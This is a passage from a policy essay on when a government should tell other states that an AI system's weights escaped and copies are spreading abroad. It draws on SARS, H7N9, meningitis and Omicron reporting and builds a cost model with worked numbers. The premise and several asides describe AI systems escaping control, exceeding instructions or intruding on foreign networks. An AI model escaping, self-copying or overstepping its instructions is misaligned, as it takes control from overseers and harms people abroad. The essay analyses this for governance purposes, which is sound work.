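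Guangdong announced the SARS outbreak on 10 February, 87 days after the first identified case, according to *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19*. By then, rumours had been spreading for weeks. *The Impacts on Health, Society, and Economy of SARS and H7N9 Outbreaks* describes panic buying of vinegar and a herbal remedy called banlangen, which began in the city of Heyuan in early January and gradually spread across the province.

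In late February an infected doctor from Guangdong spent one night at a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 people, including travellers who carried the disease to Toronto, Singapore and Vietnam. China still did not let World Health Organization (WHO) teams visit Guangdong until early April, although Malani and Laxminarayan note that Chinese scientists had found evidence of a new coronavirus in February.

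On 3 April the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told reporters that the disease was under control and that Beijing had only 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, knew from colleagues that one military hospital in the city had about 60. He wrote to two television stations, but neither reported what he told them. *Time* magazine published his account on 8 April. WHO experts then visited military hospitals in Beijing and said publicly that the official figures were too low. On 20 April the government raised Beijing's count from 37 cases to 339, and Zhang and Beijing's mayor, Meng Xuenong, lost their party posts.

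By the end of the SARS epidemic, the WHO had received reports of 8,098 probable cases and 774 deaths, according to *HIV/AIDS, SARS, and COVID-19*. In *Learning from SARS*, Knobler, Mahmoud and Lemon (2004) put China's share at more than 5,300 infections and 349 deaths.

The economic damage from SARS was large, but most of it probably was not a penalty for hiding anything. Lencucha and Bandara report that hotels in China lost 80% of their guests, and cite an estimate that the outbreak cost the world economy 40 billion US dollars. *Plagues, Public Health, and Politics* describes Hong Kong's authorities as more open, but the number of visitors there still fell by more than half. Canada also reported its cases, and the WHO advised travellers to avoid Toronto anyway. Tourists seem to have stayed away from places with SARS whether or not the local government had been honest about it.

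Delay made the epidemic worse. Malani and Laxminarayan estimate that earlier reporting could have saved many hundreds of lives. This harm came from going without help and is not part of the penalty for concealment.

The remaining losses are the penalty for concealment. Two senior officials lost their posts. Refusing entry to the WHO teams kept the world's attention on China, and in late April the new premier, Wen Jiabao, had to reassure South-East Asian leaders in person at a summit in Bangkok. The WHO's new power to act on unofficial reports also left China with less control over what the world would hear about its next outbreak. Nobody appears to have put a figure on these losses. They look small beside 40 billion dollars, and China's economy still grew by about 10% that year.

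In *China's Response to SARS*, written in the middle of the crisis, Fewsmith expected SARS to have a significant effect that would take a long time to appear. Fewsmith rejected both the view of commentators who called SARS "China's Chernobyl" and expected far-reaching political change, and the view of those who expected no change.

### Whether China reported faster afterwards

If the penalty for hiding SARS was large enough to matter, China should have reported its next dangerous outbreak sooner. In February 2013 people in and around Shanghai fell ill with H7N9, a bird flu virus that had never been found in humans before. Chinese scientists identified it at the end of March. Within about two days, on 31 March, the government notified the WHO, and it also published the virus's genetic sequence. The notification came about six weeks after the first illness, roughly half the time Guangdong took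 to first announce SARS.

The penalty for concealment is only one possible reason China reported the H7N9 outbreak. China had built a much better disease-reporting system since 2003, and the revised international rules required notification within 24 hours. H7N9 also rarely passed from person to person, so the government had less reason to fear travel bans. Reporting was still expensive, since the outbreak cost China an estimated 6.5 billion dollars, much of it in the poultry trade.

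The first public notice of COVID-19 came sooner still. *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* counts about 23 days from the first illness to the announcement in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. But a government can give early notice and still withhold information. *Declining Public Health Protections within Autocratic Regimes* accuses the authorities of jailing doctors and journalists and holding back crucial information. It also quotes the political scientist Andrew Price-Smith, who judged that SARS had brought "only ephemeral change" in global governance. Lencucha and Bandara were more cautious, writing that it might be some time before anyone learned how much China had deliberately withheld.

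If the SARS penalty changed China's behaviour, it seems to have led China to make its first announcement sooner, but not to be much more candid in later ones. State A could react to a penalty in the same way, by quickly sending B, C and D a warning that contains very little information.

### An accident mistaken for an attack

Unlike a viral outbreak, a computer intrusion might have been ordered by somebody, so the second part of the penalty could be much larger for A than it was for China in 2003, especially since D is a rival.

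Several American and Chinese specialists raised this danger in 2026. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports on proposals by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Sisson points out that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or be compromised, and that the country under attack might struggle to tell whether its rival had ordered the action. Jiang worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. He proposes a military hotline that would let a government say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

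Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, has similarly warned that other states may increasingly see system failures as "hostile intent". Xiao Qian, an AI governance scholar at Tsinghua University, told Channel 4 News that such incidents are more dangerous when two countries have little trust in each other. Zilan Qian, of the think tank GovAI, argued in the same article that each side needs a channel to convince the other that its AI agents acted on their own.

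A channel between two governments may not be enough to assure either one that the other is not deliberately attacking it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how the US or China would give the other that assurance.

These are expert judgements about something that, as far as the public knows, has not happened. The nearest episode involved a false report rather than an intrusion. According to The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo*, American warplanes were in the air before officials realised that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

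D might misread the intrusion even if A warned it promptly, so the concealment penalty should include only the risk that A's silence adds. Suppose that D initially puts the chance that an intrusion like this is an attack at 20%, and that an attacker would never announce it. If half of all states with a runaway system warn the victim, A's silence raises D's estimate to 33%. If 90% do, the estimate rises to 71%. If none do, D learns nothing from the silence and its estimate stays at 20%.

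The penalty therefore depends on what other states usually do. Governments have no settled practice of warning each other about AI incidents, so A could fairly plausibly say today that its silence was normal. A working channel between the United States and China would make such warnings easier. If the two governments used it regularly, silence would also look worse.

A warning is also persuasive because an attacker would not want to send a similar one. Sharing the machine addresses and file fingerprints that help D remove the copies would ruin a real operation. An attacker could still give up a few copies to protect the rest, so even a full and early warning would not completely reassure D.

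The warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, has questioned the existing military hotline because Chinese officials refused American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days. If D works the same way, its armed forces might respond before A's explanation reached them, and A would gain less by telling D.

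A promise to keep humans in control of military AI could make a late explanation less convincing. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the two presidents reached an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. If A had made such a promise and D found A's system in its military networks, D might assume that a person had approved the operation. The promise would not cover a private company's model, but A would have to persuade D that the model really did belong to a private company.

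### Legal responsibility for not warning

The best-known precedent for holding a state responsible for failing to warn others is the Corfu Channel case. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in its favour in April 1949 by eleven votes to five.

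The court never established who had laid the mines. It held that Albania must have known about them because it watched the channel so closely that nobody could have mined it unnoticed. The court accepted indirect evidence of this, since a victim usually cannot collect direct proof on another state's territory. Albania should therefore have warned shipping in general and the approaching British ships in particular. Even if someone had laid the mines the night before, Albania had time to warn the ships, because lookouts had reported them almost two hours before the first explosion. The court based its ruling partly on every state's duty not to knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights.

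The ruling applies to A only by analogy, because the mines were in Albania's own waters, whereas the copies of the system run on machines in B, C and D. The comparison is closer if the system is still attacking foreign computers from servers in A and A's government knows it. States also disagree about whether the duty applies to computer operations. In 2015 a United Nations expert group listed it among voluntary norms. France has since said it considers the duty binding, while Israel has expressed doubt.

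Article 17 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm is more direct. The commission is a United Nations body that drafts and clarifies international law. When a hazardous activity causes an emergency, the article requires the state where it takes place to notify any state likely to be affected "without delay", by the fastest means it has, and to pass on all relevant information. Another article lets the notifying state withhold data vital to its national security or that would reveal industrial secrets, so A would not have to hand over the weights.

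However, the articles cover only activities that risk significant harm through their "physical consequences". The commission had in mind activities like running chemical plants and dams. The articles might cover a model that shut down a power station, but probably not one that stole medical records. They have also never become a treaty, and a government that ignores them faces no fixed penalty.

Neither source is likely to cost a large state much money. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented in some form, and the United States, China and Russia do not accept its general jurisdiction. Albania refused to pay the damages, and the dispute was settled only in 1992. No state brought a claim against the Soviet Union over Chernobyl.

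National courts offer victims little more. The US state of Missouri sued China over COVID-19, but in 2024 a federal appeals court held that China's immunity as a state barred the claims about hiding the outbreak, and allowed only a claim about hoarding protective equipment. In 2025 a judge awarded Missouri about $24 billion on that claim, but China does not recognise the judgment.

A's developer has no such immunity. Even if it kept quiet on the government's orders, customers and victims in B and C could sue it in their own courts, and its internal messages might become evidence of what A's government knew. When the home state is powerful, the legal risk therefore falls mainly on its companies.

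The Corfu case also has a lesson for a government tempted to clean up in secret. Three weeks after the explosions, Britain swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent. The court unanimously held that this violated Albania's sovereignty, even though the mines had killed British sailors.

### Less help next time

States sometimes stop cooperating when they feel deceived. Lencucha and Bandara describe how Indonesia shared samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus with laboratories linked to the WHO, then stopped after discovering that drug companies were patenting modified strains. The WHO introduced a new agreement on sharing viruses and vaccines in 2011, after a dispute of about five years.

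China does not seem to have suffered in this way after SARS. Foreign health agencies worked with it more closely afterwards, presumably because they wanted to hear about the next outbreak. Helpers often act in their own interest, and B would want the copies off its cloud computers even if it were furious with A.

A is more likely to lose the help that benefits only A. B might stop passing on its own intelligence about threats to A's developers, for example, or refuse to keep A's name out of the press. B might also check every address A sent before acting on it, and by then the copies could have moved.

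### Reasons the penalty might be small

Other governments may decide not to punish a state that hid something. Malani and Laxminarayan's mathematical model of when countries report disease outbreaks includes no punishment for a country whose hidden outbreak has become an epidemic. They consider it politically unacceptable "to kick a country when it is down". But an epidemic kills many people in the country that hid it, whereas A's system may do all its damage abroad, so sympathy is less likely to protect A. B and C might still hold back their complaints until the copies were gone, because they would need the engineers of A's developer during the clean-up.

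Penalties also fade. Meng, the mayor who lost his post over SARS, was a provincial governor by 2008. A's officials might reasonably expect a few bad months and then a return to normal.

A powerful state may even be able to punish its accusers. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. Over the following months China imposed heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine. It officially blamed unfair pricing, but many Australians saw the tariffs as retaliation, and smaller countries could see that they might be punished too if they asked questions. This weakens premise 6 most for the states where the most capable AI systems are likely to originate. But tariffs cannot convince a nuclear-armed rival that an intrusion was an accident.

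The people who decide to hide an event may not be the ones penalized for it. The Soviet leaders who hid the Mayak explosion had left power long before their country acknowledged it. A minister in A who expects to leave office within a year may care little about a penalty three years away. A successor can admit the event and blame the previous government. China's new leaders were in a similar position in April 2003, since they had taken over only months earlier, although they dismissed serving officials rather than blaming their predecessors.

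A could also claim that it had not known. OpenAI could say this truthfully about Hugging Face, and a government might be believed too, since developers do miss their own incidents. But in the hypothetical, the company told A's government on the day it found the copies. Messages and minutes will record this, and perhaps 200 people will know the claim is false. If one of them talks, A will be found to have both hidden the event and lied about it.

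A government can claim ignorance more safely if it has arranged not to know. If other states punish only those that knew and kept quiet, a government can avoid the penalty by not requiring its developers to report incidents. Malani and Laxminarayan find a similar effect with disease, where a country that gains less by reporting an outbreak has less reason to look for one.

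## When telling costs less than hiding

Better containment and escape from the concealment penalty are separate reasons to warn other states, but A's government has only one decision to make. The two reasons together may justify a warning even when neither would alone. Officials can check this with a short inequality if they are willing to put rough values on six quantities:

- *C* is what A loses because the event becomes known.
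- *R* is the concealment penalty.
- *L* is A's own loss if containment fails.
- *p*₀ is the chance that A contains the system alone.
- *p*₁ is the chance that A contains it with foreign help.
- *q* is the chance that others find out if A hides the event.

The letters are in italics because C without italics is one of the host states.

If A tells, it pays *C* for certain and still loses *L* if containment fails despite the help. Its expected cost, the average over the possible outcomes weighted by their chances, is *C* + (1 − *p*₁)*L*. If A hides, it pays *C* and *R* only if others find out, but it has to manage containment alone. Its expected cost is then *q*(*C* + *R*) + (1 − *p*₀)*L*. Telling is cheaper when the first sum is smaller than the second, which simplifies to:

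(*p*₁ − *p*₀)*L* + *qR* > (1 − *q*)*C*

The left side is what A gains by telling. It consists of the value of foreign help, (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*L*, and the penalty A avoids, *qR*. The right side is what A can expect to save by hiding, which is the cost of telling multiplied by the chance that the secret lasts.

A higher chance of exposure favours telling because A becomes more likely to face the penalty and secrecy becomes less likely to save it the cost of telling. Suppose that the cost of telling, *C*, is 10 and the penalty, *R*, is 5. If the chance of exposure, *q*, rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the expected penalty, *qR*, grows by 0.5 and the expected saving from secrecy, (1 − *q*)*C*, shrinks by 1. Two-thirds of the effect therefore comes from the smaller expected saving.

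This matters if other governments hardly punish concealment. If *R* is zero, the risk of being found out could never by itself justify telling, because A would lose exactly as much by being found out as by telling. But if exposure were likely, A would still need less foreign help to make telling worthwhile.

### Three worked cases

The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. In every case *C* is 10, *R* is 5 and *L* is 40.

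| Case | Chance of containment, alone and with help | *q* | Gain from telling | Saving from hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contained at home | The same | 0.1 | 0.5 | 9 | Hide |
| Spread, help useful | 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.4 | 10 | 6 | Tell |
| Spread, help useless | The same | 0.4 | 2 | 6 | Hide |

When the developer can contain the system at home, foreign help adds nothing and few outsiders have a chance to notice. If A warned other states, it would give up 9 to avoid an expected penalty of 0.5.

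When the system has spread and help is useful, telling costs A 30 in total and hiding costs it 34. The difference is modest because containment fails half the time even with help. It also depends on *L*, the loss A itself would suffer from a failure. If *L* were below 20, A would do better to hide.

Help may be useless because the host states refuse it, or because the copies are on household devices in too many countries to clean. In that case, A does better to hide unless exposure is very likely or the penalty is very large. Telling becomes the better choice when *q* passes about 0.67. It would also be better if *R* rose to 20, since the expected penalty would then be 8, which is more than the saving of 6.

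With the same values of *C*, *R* and *L*, the rule gives the least improvement in containment that would make telling worthwhile.

| Chance of exposure | Help must raise the chance of containment by more than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25 percentage points |
| 0.1 | 21 points |
| 0.4 | 10 points |
| 0.6 | 2.5 points |
| 0.67 | 0 points |

If twenty foreign parties each had an independent 5% chance of exposing A, *q* would be 0.64, and help would need to add only about one percentage point. Officials who can't estimate *p*₀ and *p*₁ separately may still be able to judge whether help would add that much.

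The rule assigns a single cost to telling, but a private warning may cost less than a public one. Suppose a confidential warning to the three host states costs A 4, and A bears the other 6 only if the event becomes public, which has a 40% chance. The warning then costs 6.4 on average. Where help is useless, hiding costs 6, so hiding is only slightly better instead of clearly better, as long as the hosts are likely to keep quiet.

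### Harm to people abroad

*L* counts only A's own losses. If copies of the system shut down hospitals in B, A counts the harm to patients only in *R*, where it adds to B's anger at not having been warned.

This omission matters most when help is useless. A warning that does nothing for containment might still give B's hospitals time to disconnect their networks. Because all of that benefit goes to B, A should hide the incident under the rule, no matter how many patients are at risk, unless B's likely reaction makes *R* large enough. The rule describes only what serves A's interests, and a government can have good reasons to warn others even when doing so is against its interests.

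A government that cares about people abroad could add some of their losses to *L*. If a failure would cause losses of 200 in other countries and A weighted these at a tenth of its own, *L* would rise from 40 to 60. That would strengthen the case for telling when help is useful, but it would change nothing when help is useless, because the rule multiplies *L* by the improvement from help, which is then zero. A would have to count the warning's value to B's hospitals separately.

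### A signalling game about disease

No government is publicly known to have faced this decision about a stray AI system, so the rule can't be tested directly. But governments have faced a similar decision about disease many times. *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011) models it as a signalling game, in which one player has information that the others can only infer from its actions.

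The 2007 draft of Malani and Laxminarayan's model has three players: a country, its trading partners and the WHO. The country decides how much to spend on looking for disease and, if it finds evidence of an outbreak, whether to report it. After a report, the WHO sends medical help and the trading partners impose sanctions, meaning restrictions on trade and travel. The help makes the outbreak less likely to become an epidemic, and the sanctions reduce the number of people an epidemic would kill abroad.

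In the simplest version, the country reports if the sanctions would cost it less than the medical help is worth. The value of the help is the reduction in the chance of an epidemic multiplied by the deaths an epidemic would cause at home. This is A's rule with *q* set to zero, which requires (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*L* to exceed *C*. Like A, the country ignores deaths abroad, so it also spends less on looking for outbreaks than it would if it counted those deaths.

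Sanctions can easily exceed the value of the help. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours banned its food. According to Malani and Laxminarayan, Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health and productivity.

One of the model's three main results is that some sanctions encourage reporting. Trading partners may restrict trade with a country because they fear an outbreak that it has missed or hidden. In 2005, for example, Vietnam banned poultry from 16 countries as a precaution against bird flu. A country that already faces such restrictions loses less by reporting, because it bears only the added restrictions that follow a report.

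The same reasoning applies to A. Suppose B and state C already keep A's models out of their ministries because they assume A hides its accidents, and that A loses *S* as a result for as long as it stays silent. The saving from hiding then falls to (1 − *q*)(*C* − *S*). Where help is useless, A does better to tell once *S* exceeds about 6.7. But general suspicion would also hurt states with nothing to report.

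Better tests may not lead to more reports. A reliable test makes a report more convincing, so trading partners react to it more harshly. It also makes silence more reassuring, so they relax their precautions against countries that report nothing. Both changes make reporting less attractive relative to silence. But better tests also spare countries some false alarms and bring more medical help after a report, so overall they could either increase or decrease reporting.

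Better monitoring by A's developers could create the same problem. If other governments believed that the developers almost never missed an escape, they would take A's silence as evidence that none had happened, and A would have more to lose by disclosing one.

The remaining result is that more accurate rumours are less likely to discourage reporting than more accurate tests, though the total effect is again uncertain. Rumours and other informal reports, which the government does not control, make trading partners more suspicious of a silent country, so silence does it more harm. A security firm's report of strange AI activity in state C might put similar pressure on state A, even if the firm did not know whose system it had found.

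The draft also explains how precautionary sanctions might persuade countries to accept outside audits. Trading partners that can't tell a safe country from a risky one set their precautions for the average country. If the WHO could credibly audit disease risk, the safest countries would ask for an audit to escape those precautions. The average risk among the others would then be higher, so trading partners would tighten their precautions, and the next safest countries would ask too. Under certain conditions, this would continue until only the riskiest country remained unaudited. No international body could credibly audit AI risk today, and A might not want a foreign auditor to see its developer's security.

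### Meningitis reports from 54 countries

*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) tested whether such incentives affect what countries report. It used reports of meningococcal meningitis, a dangerous bacterial infection, from 54 African countries for the years 1966 to 2002. Two policy changes in that period altered what a country could expect after reporting an outbreak.

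In 1987 meningitis broke out during the Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. From 1988 Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated, and its officials reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries where the disease was common. The vaccine cost $55, which many of these travellers could not afford. A government that reported cases might therefore have made the journey harder for its own citizens.

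After a large epidemic in 1996, the WHO set up a group to supply subsidised vaccines. To receive them, a country had to show that its weekly cases had passed a set threshold, so reporting an outbreak now brought help that a government could not get by staying silent.

The statistical analysis covers yearly changes in the share of countries reporting any cases from 1980 to 2002. Compared with the trend before the Saudi rule, the share fell by an additional 5 percentage points a year while only that rule was in force. Once countries could get the vaccines, it rose by an additional 6.2 points a year. Both changes are in the direction the signalling game predicts.

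Other things might have changed how African governments reported disease in those years, so Laxminarayan and colleagues also looked at measles, which neither policy covered. Measles reports showed no similar changes. When they compared meningitis reports with measles reports, the fall shrank to 3.4 points a year and became statistically weak, but the rise remained at 6.6 points. The evidence that help encourages reporting is therefore stronger than the evidence that the Saudi rule discouraged it.

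The fall was much larger outside the "meningitis belt", a group of 21 countries with a history of outbreaks. Laxminarayan and colleagues suggest that countries in the belt could not credibly claim to have no cases. In the rule for A, they had a high *q*, so they would have gained little by staying silent.

The study has no independent count of actual outbreaks, so it can't show directly that any government hid one. The vaccine programme also introduced a standard method for reporting cases, which may explain part of the rise. Laxminarayan and colleagues doubt that the method explains the whole rise, because it should have mattered most inside the belt, but the rise was larger outside. They caution that a study of this kind cannot prove cause and effect. The study also measures whether a country reported any cases in a year, not whether it gave an early warning.

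### When the WHO could publish without consent

Xincheng Ge tested the effect of exposure more directly, using the reform after SARS that let the WHO publicise an outbreak without the affected government's consent.

Ge (2025) argues in *Empowered by Information* that the chance of the WHO speaking first should matter most for isolated countries. A travel ban on a country with close ties to other states hurts those states too, so they tend to send help and impose few restrictions. Such a country would report an outbreak anyway. An isolated country can expect harsh restrictions and little help, so it has reason to stay silent unless the WHO is likely to report the outbreak first.

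Ge used the WHO's published outbreak reports for 151 countries from 1996 to 2019, and measured isolation by how far a country's votes in the United Nations General Assembly differed from the United States' votes. After the reform, reports from isolated countries increased relative to those from other countries. There was no such increase for countries isolated from China or Russia. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the estimate with the most statistical controls is more than four times as large as the simplest one.

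A published report also doesn't prove that the government cooperated, so Ge repeated the analysis using only the reports that showed some sign of government cooperation, and the result held. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* links the internet and a free press, two other ways an outbreak can be exposed, to faster reporting, though the association may have several explanations.

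Ge's argument suggests that *C* depends partly on how much other countries need the home state. If hospitals and banks in B run on models from A, B's government would hurt its own economy by banning those models. A leading AI power might therefore have less to fear from trade restrictions than a small country with one ambitious developer. But this dependence would not protect the leading power from losing prestige, or from a rival that learned of a weakness.

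### Omicron and the price of a warning

A's officials can estimate *C*, but its size will depend largely on how other governments respond. South Africa's experience in 2021 shows how quickly they can respond.

South Africa reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus on 24 November, according to the WHO (2021). Two days later the WHO classed it as a variant of concern and named it Omicron. By 28 November, 56 countries had reportedly introduced travel measures. The WHO advised against blanket bans, saying they would not stop the variant spreading internationally and could discourage countries from sharing data. The airline association IATA (2021) asked governments to lift the bans immediately.

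*Omicron*, a journal article on the lessons of the variant's discovery, names Britain as the first country to ban flights from southern Africa. Britain lifted its ban on 15 December, by which time Omicron was the dominant strain there anyway. The southern African countries that had given the warning suffered severe economic harm, especially in tourism, according to *The End of the Beginning?*. Patients there were also often the last to receive the updated vaccines, which companies had developed with the help of data shared by the region's scientists.

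Hiding the variant might not have served South Africa any better. Its scientists and their colleagues in Botswana had quickly shared the variant's genetic data with researchers around the world, so the discovery would probably have come out within days. With *q* close to one, hiding saves almost nothing, however large *C* is. South Africa's government may also have reported the variant simply because it thought it should, and we can't tell these motives apart from a single case.

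Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, argues that states have an incentive to conceal outbreaks because other states cannot credibly promise to avoid excessive restrictions once an outbreak is public. During the 2009 flu pandemic, 47 states imposed trade or travel barriers against the WHO's advice. Worsnop (2016), in *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*, argues that governments used these barriers as political cover to avoid losing support at home.

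Some bans also protect the country that imposes them, which makes it even harder for governments to refrain from using them. *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions* estimates that Canada's five-month ban on flights from India in 2021 reduced separate introductions of the Delta variant from a predicted 1,109 to 206. The benefit faded as Delta spread through other countries.

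Part of the cost is beyond any government's control. Lencucha and Bandara note that travellers and companies also stay away by choice, and that neighbouring countries can suffer along with the one that reports. They cite a finding that tourism fell throughout Africa after an Ebola outbreak. If A admitted that one company's model had spread, customers in B might cancel contracts with A's other AI companies, or with companies in a neighbouring country.

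B could still try to lower *C* in advance, for instance by agreeing not to ban a developer's models over an accident that the developer's government had reported promptly. A would have to judge whether B's ministers would keep to this agreement once the accident was in the news.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats the event as A's only dealing with these governments. Malani and Laxminarayan's draft has the same limitation, and they suggest studying repeated encounters. If A and B both have AI developers, either could be the home state next time. B then has a reason to respond mildly to A's warning, so that A will warn it again and will be equally mild when B has an accident. Repeated dealings could therefore lower *C*, but they could also raise it for a state that starts to look careless when it sends its third warning in a year.

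The rule also assumes that A's government acts as one person. Suppose the minister who decides would take all the blame for an admission, but only a quarter of the loss from a failure would fall on the minister's department. For this minister, *L* is 10 instead of 40. Even when help is useful, the gain from telling falls from 10 to 4, which is less than the saving of 6, so the minister would prefer to hide something that A as a whole would do better to reveal.

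Local officials sometimes face such a conflict over disease. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, a study of epidemiologists who investigate outbreaks, quotes one who worked on cholera in a tourist town that did not want to officially declare an outbreak because it feared for its tourism. The study also lists staff's lack of authority to report as a barrier. An engineer in A's cyber agency might likewise be certain that B needs a warning but have no authority to send one.

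Another simplification is that *q*, the chance of exposure, stays the same whether or not containment succeeds. A system that A removes in two days leaves fewer traces than one that runs abroad for a year. Suppose the chance of exposure is 10% if A succeeds alone and 70% if it fails. Then *q* is 0.16 if A has a 90% chance of succeeding and 0.52 if it has a 30% chance. Officials who learn that containment is going badly should therefore also raise their estimate of *q*.

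This can change the answer even when foreign help is useless. If A has only a 5% chance of containing the system, *q* rises to about 0.67, at which point telling becomes slightly better for A than hiding. A government in that position would tell because the event was going to come out anyway. It could also wait a day and reconsider, but the rule doesn't include that option.

### Where disease is a poor guide

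A travel ban can keep infected people out, at least for a while, but a ban on travel or trade with A would do nothing about copies already running in B. Other states would therefore have less reason to impose restrictions for their own protection, which might make *C* lower than it is for a disease. But B might worry that A's other models could escape too, and a rival could treat the warning as evidence of an attack.

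Foreign help also works differently. Somebody had to pay for what the vaccine programme sent to the countries that reported, whereas B would protect its own networks by removing A's copies, unless it preferred to keep the model, a temptation that vaccine donors never face.

A's system may do all its damage abroad, so A's *L* could be much smaller than that of a government hiding an epidemic. The prospect of help may therefore motivate a government in A's position less than the evidence from disease suggests.

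Health officials have also had much longer to agree on how to limit the harm a warning does to the country that gives it. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* describes a regime that grew out of an international conference on cholera in 1851. Under its two principles, states notify each other of disease and limit health measures that harm trade. Governments have often broken the second principle, as South Africa found. But a country that reports an outbreak can at least appeal to it, while A would have no such agreement to appeal to.

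The studies of meningitis and of the WHO's reform also describe averages across dozens of countries, most of which had many outbreaks to report or hide. Very few countries develop the most capable AI systems, and how one of those countries would respond to a first serious escape may depend more on the few people in charge at the time than on how countries usually behave.

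## Warning early or waiting for the facts

A's officials can check the facts before deciding whether to warn other states or hide what they know. Waiting is less cautious than it looks, even though it commits A to nothing, because the value of a warning changes in the meantime. A government that should have warned others on the first day may find a month later that it is better off hiding.

### Why delay feeds on itself

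In the worked case where foreign help was useful, help on day one is worth 8 to A, because it raises the chance of containment by 20 percentage points and A would lose 40 if containment failed. If A hides, it also has a 40% chance of being exposed and losing 15 (the 10 it would have lost by telling, plus a concealment penalty of 5), which is an expected loss of 6. By telling, A therefore gains 14 and loses 10.

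Suppose A then says nothing for 30 days. The copies have multiplied and moved, so foreign help is worth only 2. If A comes forward now, the host states will ask when it found out, and their resentment at the delay will lower its payoff by another 4.

| | Day 1 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of foreign help | 8 | 2 |
| Expected exposure cost avoided | 6 | 6 |
| **Gain from telling** | **14** | **8** |
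| Cost of telling | 10 | 10 |
| Penalty for telling late | 0 | 4 |
| **Total cost of telling** | **10** | **14** |
| Cheaper choice | Tell | Hide |

If the value of help and the late penalty change at a steady pace, A is equally well off telling or hiding after about 12 days. Each further day of silence makes hiding more attractive, even if nobody in A ever decided to hide. Officials who plan on day one to tell in a month should ask whether they will still want to by then, because if they won't, they are choosing between telling now and never telling.

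The concealment penalty gives A a reason to tell other governments on day one, when A can still avoid it. By day 30 A has already concealed the event, and the penalty could discourage it from confessing, since other governments may resent a late confession almost as much as a secret they uncovered themselves. If they punished both equally, the risk of exposure would give A no reason to confess, because confessing would bring a certain penalty of 15 and staying silent would bring only a 40% chance of the same penalty.

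Other governments could promise to forgive late confessions, but in this example A would still gain only 8 and lose 10 by confessing. Forgiveness would matter if exposure were more likely, because removing the late penalty lowers the chance of exposure above which confessing on day 30 makes sense from 80% to about 53%. But a promise of forgiveness would also make it safer to wait on day one. A penalty that started at zero and grew every day would be better, since A could always save something by speaking today instead of tomorrow, though angry governments are unlikely to keep to such a schedule.

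A late confession becomes more attractive when somebody else is about to reveal the event. If investigators in D started asking A's developer about the university's server, the chance of exposure might jump to 90%. The gain from telling would then be 15.5, again more than the cost of 14. Google confirmed Gemini's break-ins only after a newspaper asked about them, which fits this pattern. A government that confesses under this pressure may get little credit for it.

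### What can justify waiting

The developer may have raised a false alarm. Its staff might have mistaken another company's model for their own, or a customer's legitimate copy for a stray one. A would then have embarrassed itself for nothing, and B might react more slowly to its next warning.

Rechecking the evidence can be very valuable in such a case. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, retells CNN's account of the chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear parts for Iran. A senior American analyst reread the chatbot's report at the last moment and judged it baseless, and the military called off the boarding. But that check happened within a single operation, not over several weeks.

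Suppose a mistaken warning would lower A's payoff by 3. With the day-one numbers, telling at once is better than never telling if A is at least 43% sure that the event is real. Waiting two days for a check that will certainly settle the question is better than telling at once, unless A is more than about 82% sure. Waiting ten days for such a check is better than telling at once only if A is less than about 47% sure, because most of the benefit of telling is gone by the tenth day. If the copies double every hour, even two days may be too long.

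A could also be right about the event and wrong about who caused it. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) describes an October report by a team of investigators that a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent was seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division replied that the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models. If that is true, blaming Tencent's own models would have been a mistake. A's officials could make a worse one if they suspected D of stealing the weights and said so in their first message.

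Warning other states could also alert the thieves or the system itself. A might learn more by watching quietly, as the police often do with criminal networks. But its developer receives no records from copies on foreign machines, so A may have little to watch. Silence is useful only while A is learning something that will help remove the copies.

American securities law addresses a similar problem. Since 2023, listed companies have had to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of judging it material, but the attorney general can allow a delay, at first of up to 30 days, if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. This exception concerns public statements, so it is a better model for withholding news of the event from the press than from B's police. It also requires a stated reason and an end date for the delay, and A's officials could set themselves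 the same conditions.

Finally, A may not yet have fixed the flaw that let the weights out. If other developers in A use the same software, a detailed warning could show D how to steal from them. Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker straight away, then give it time to fix the flaw, often 90 days, before they publish. Similarly, A can tell the host states what they need to know to find the copies without describing how the weights got out.

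A can therefore warn other states immediately, without accusing the wrong party or exposing unrepaired flaws, if it leaves out the suspected thief and the escape route. The risk of a false alarm or of alerting someone can justify a short wait, but only if A uses the time to learn more.

### Criteria for escalating before harm

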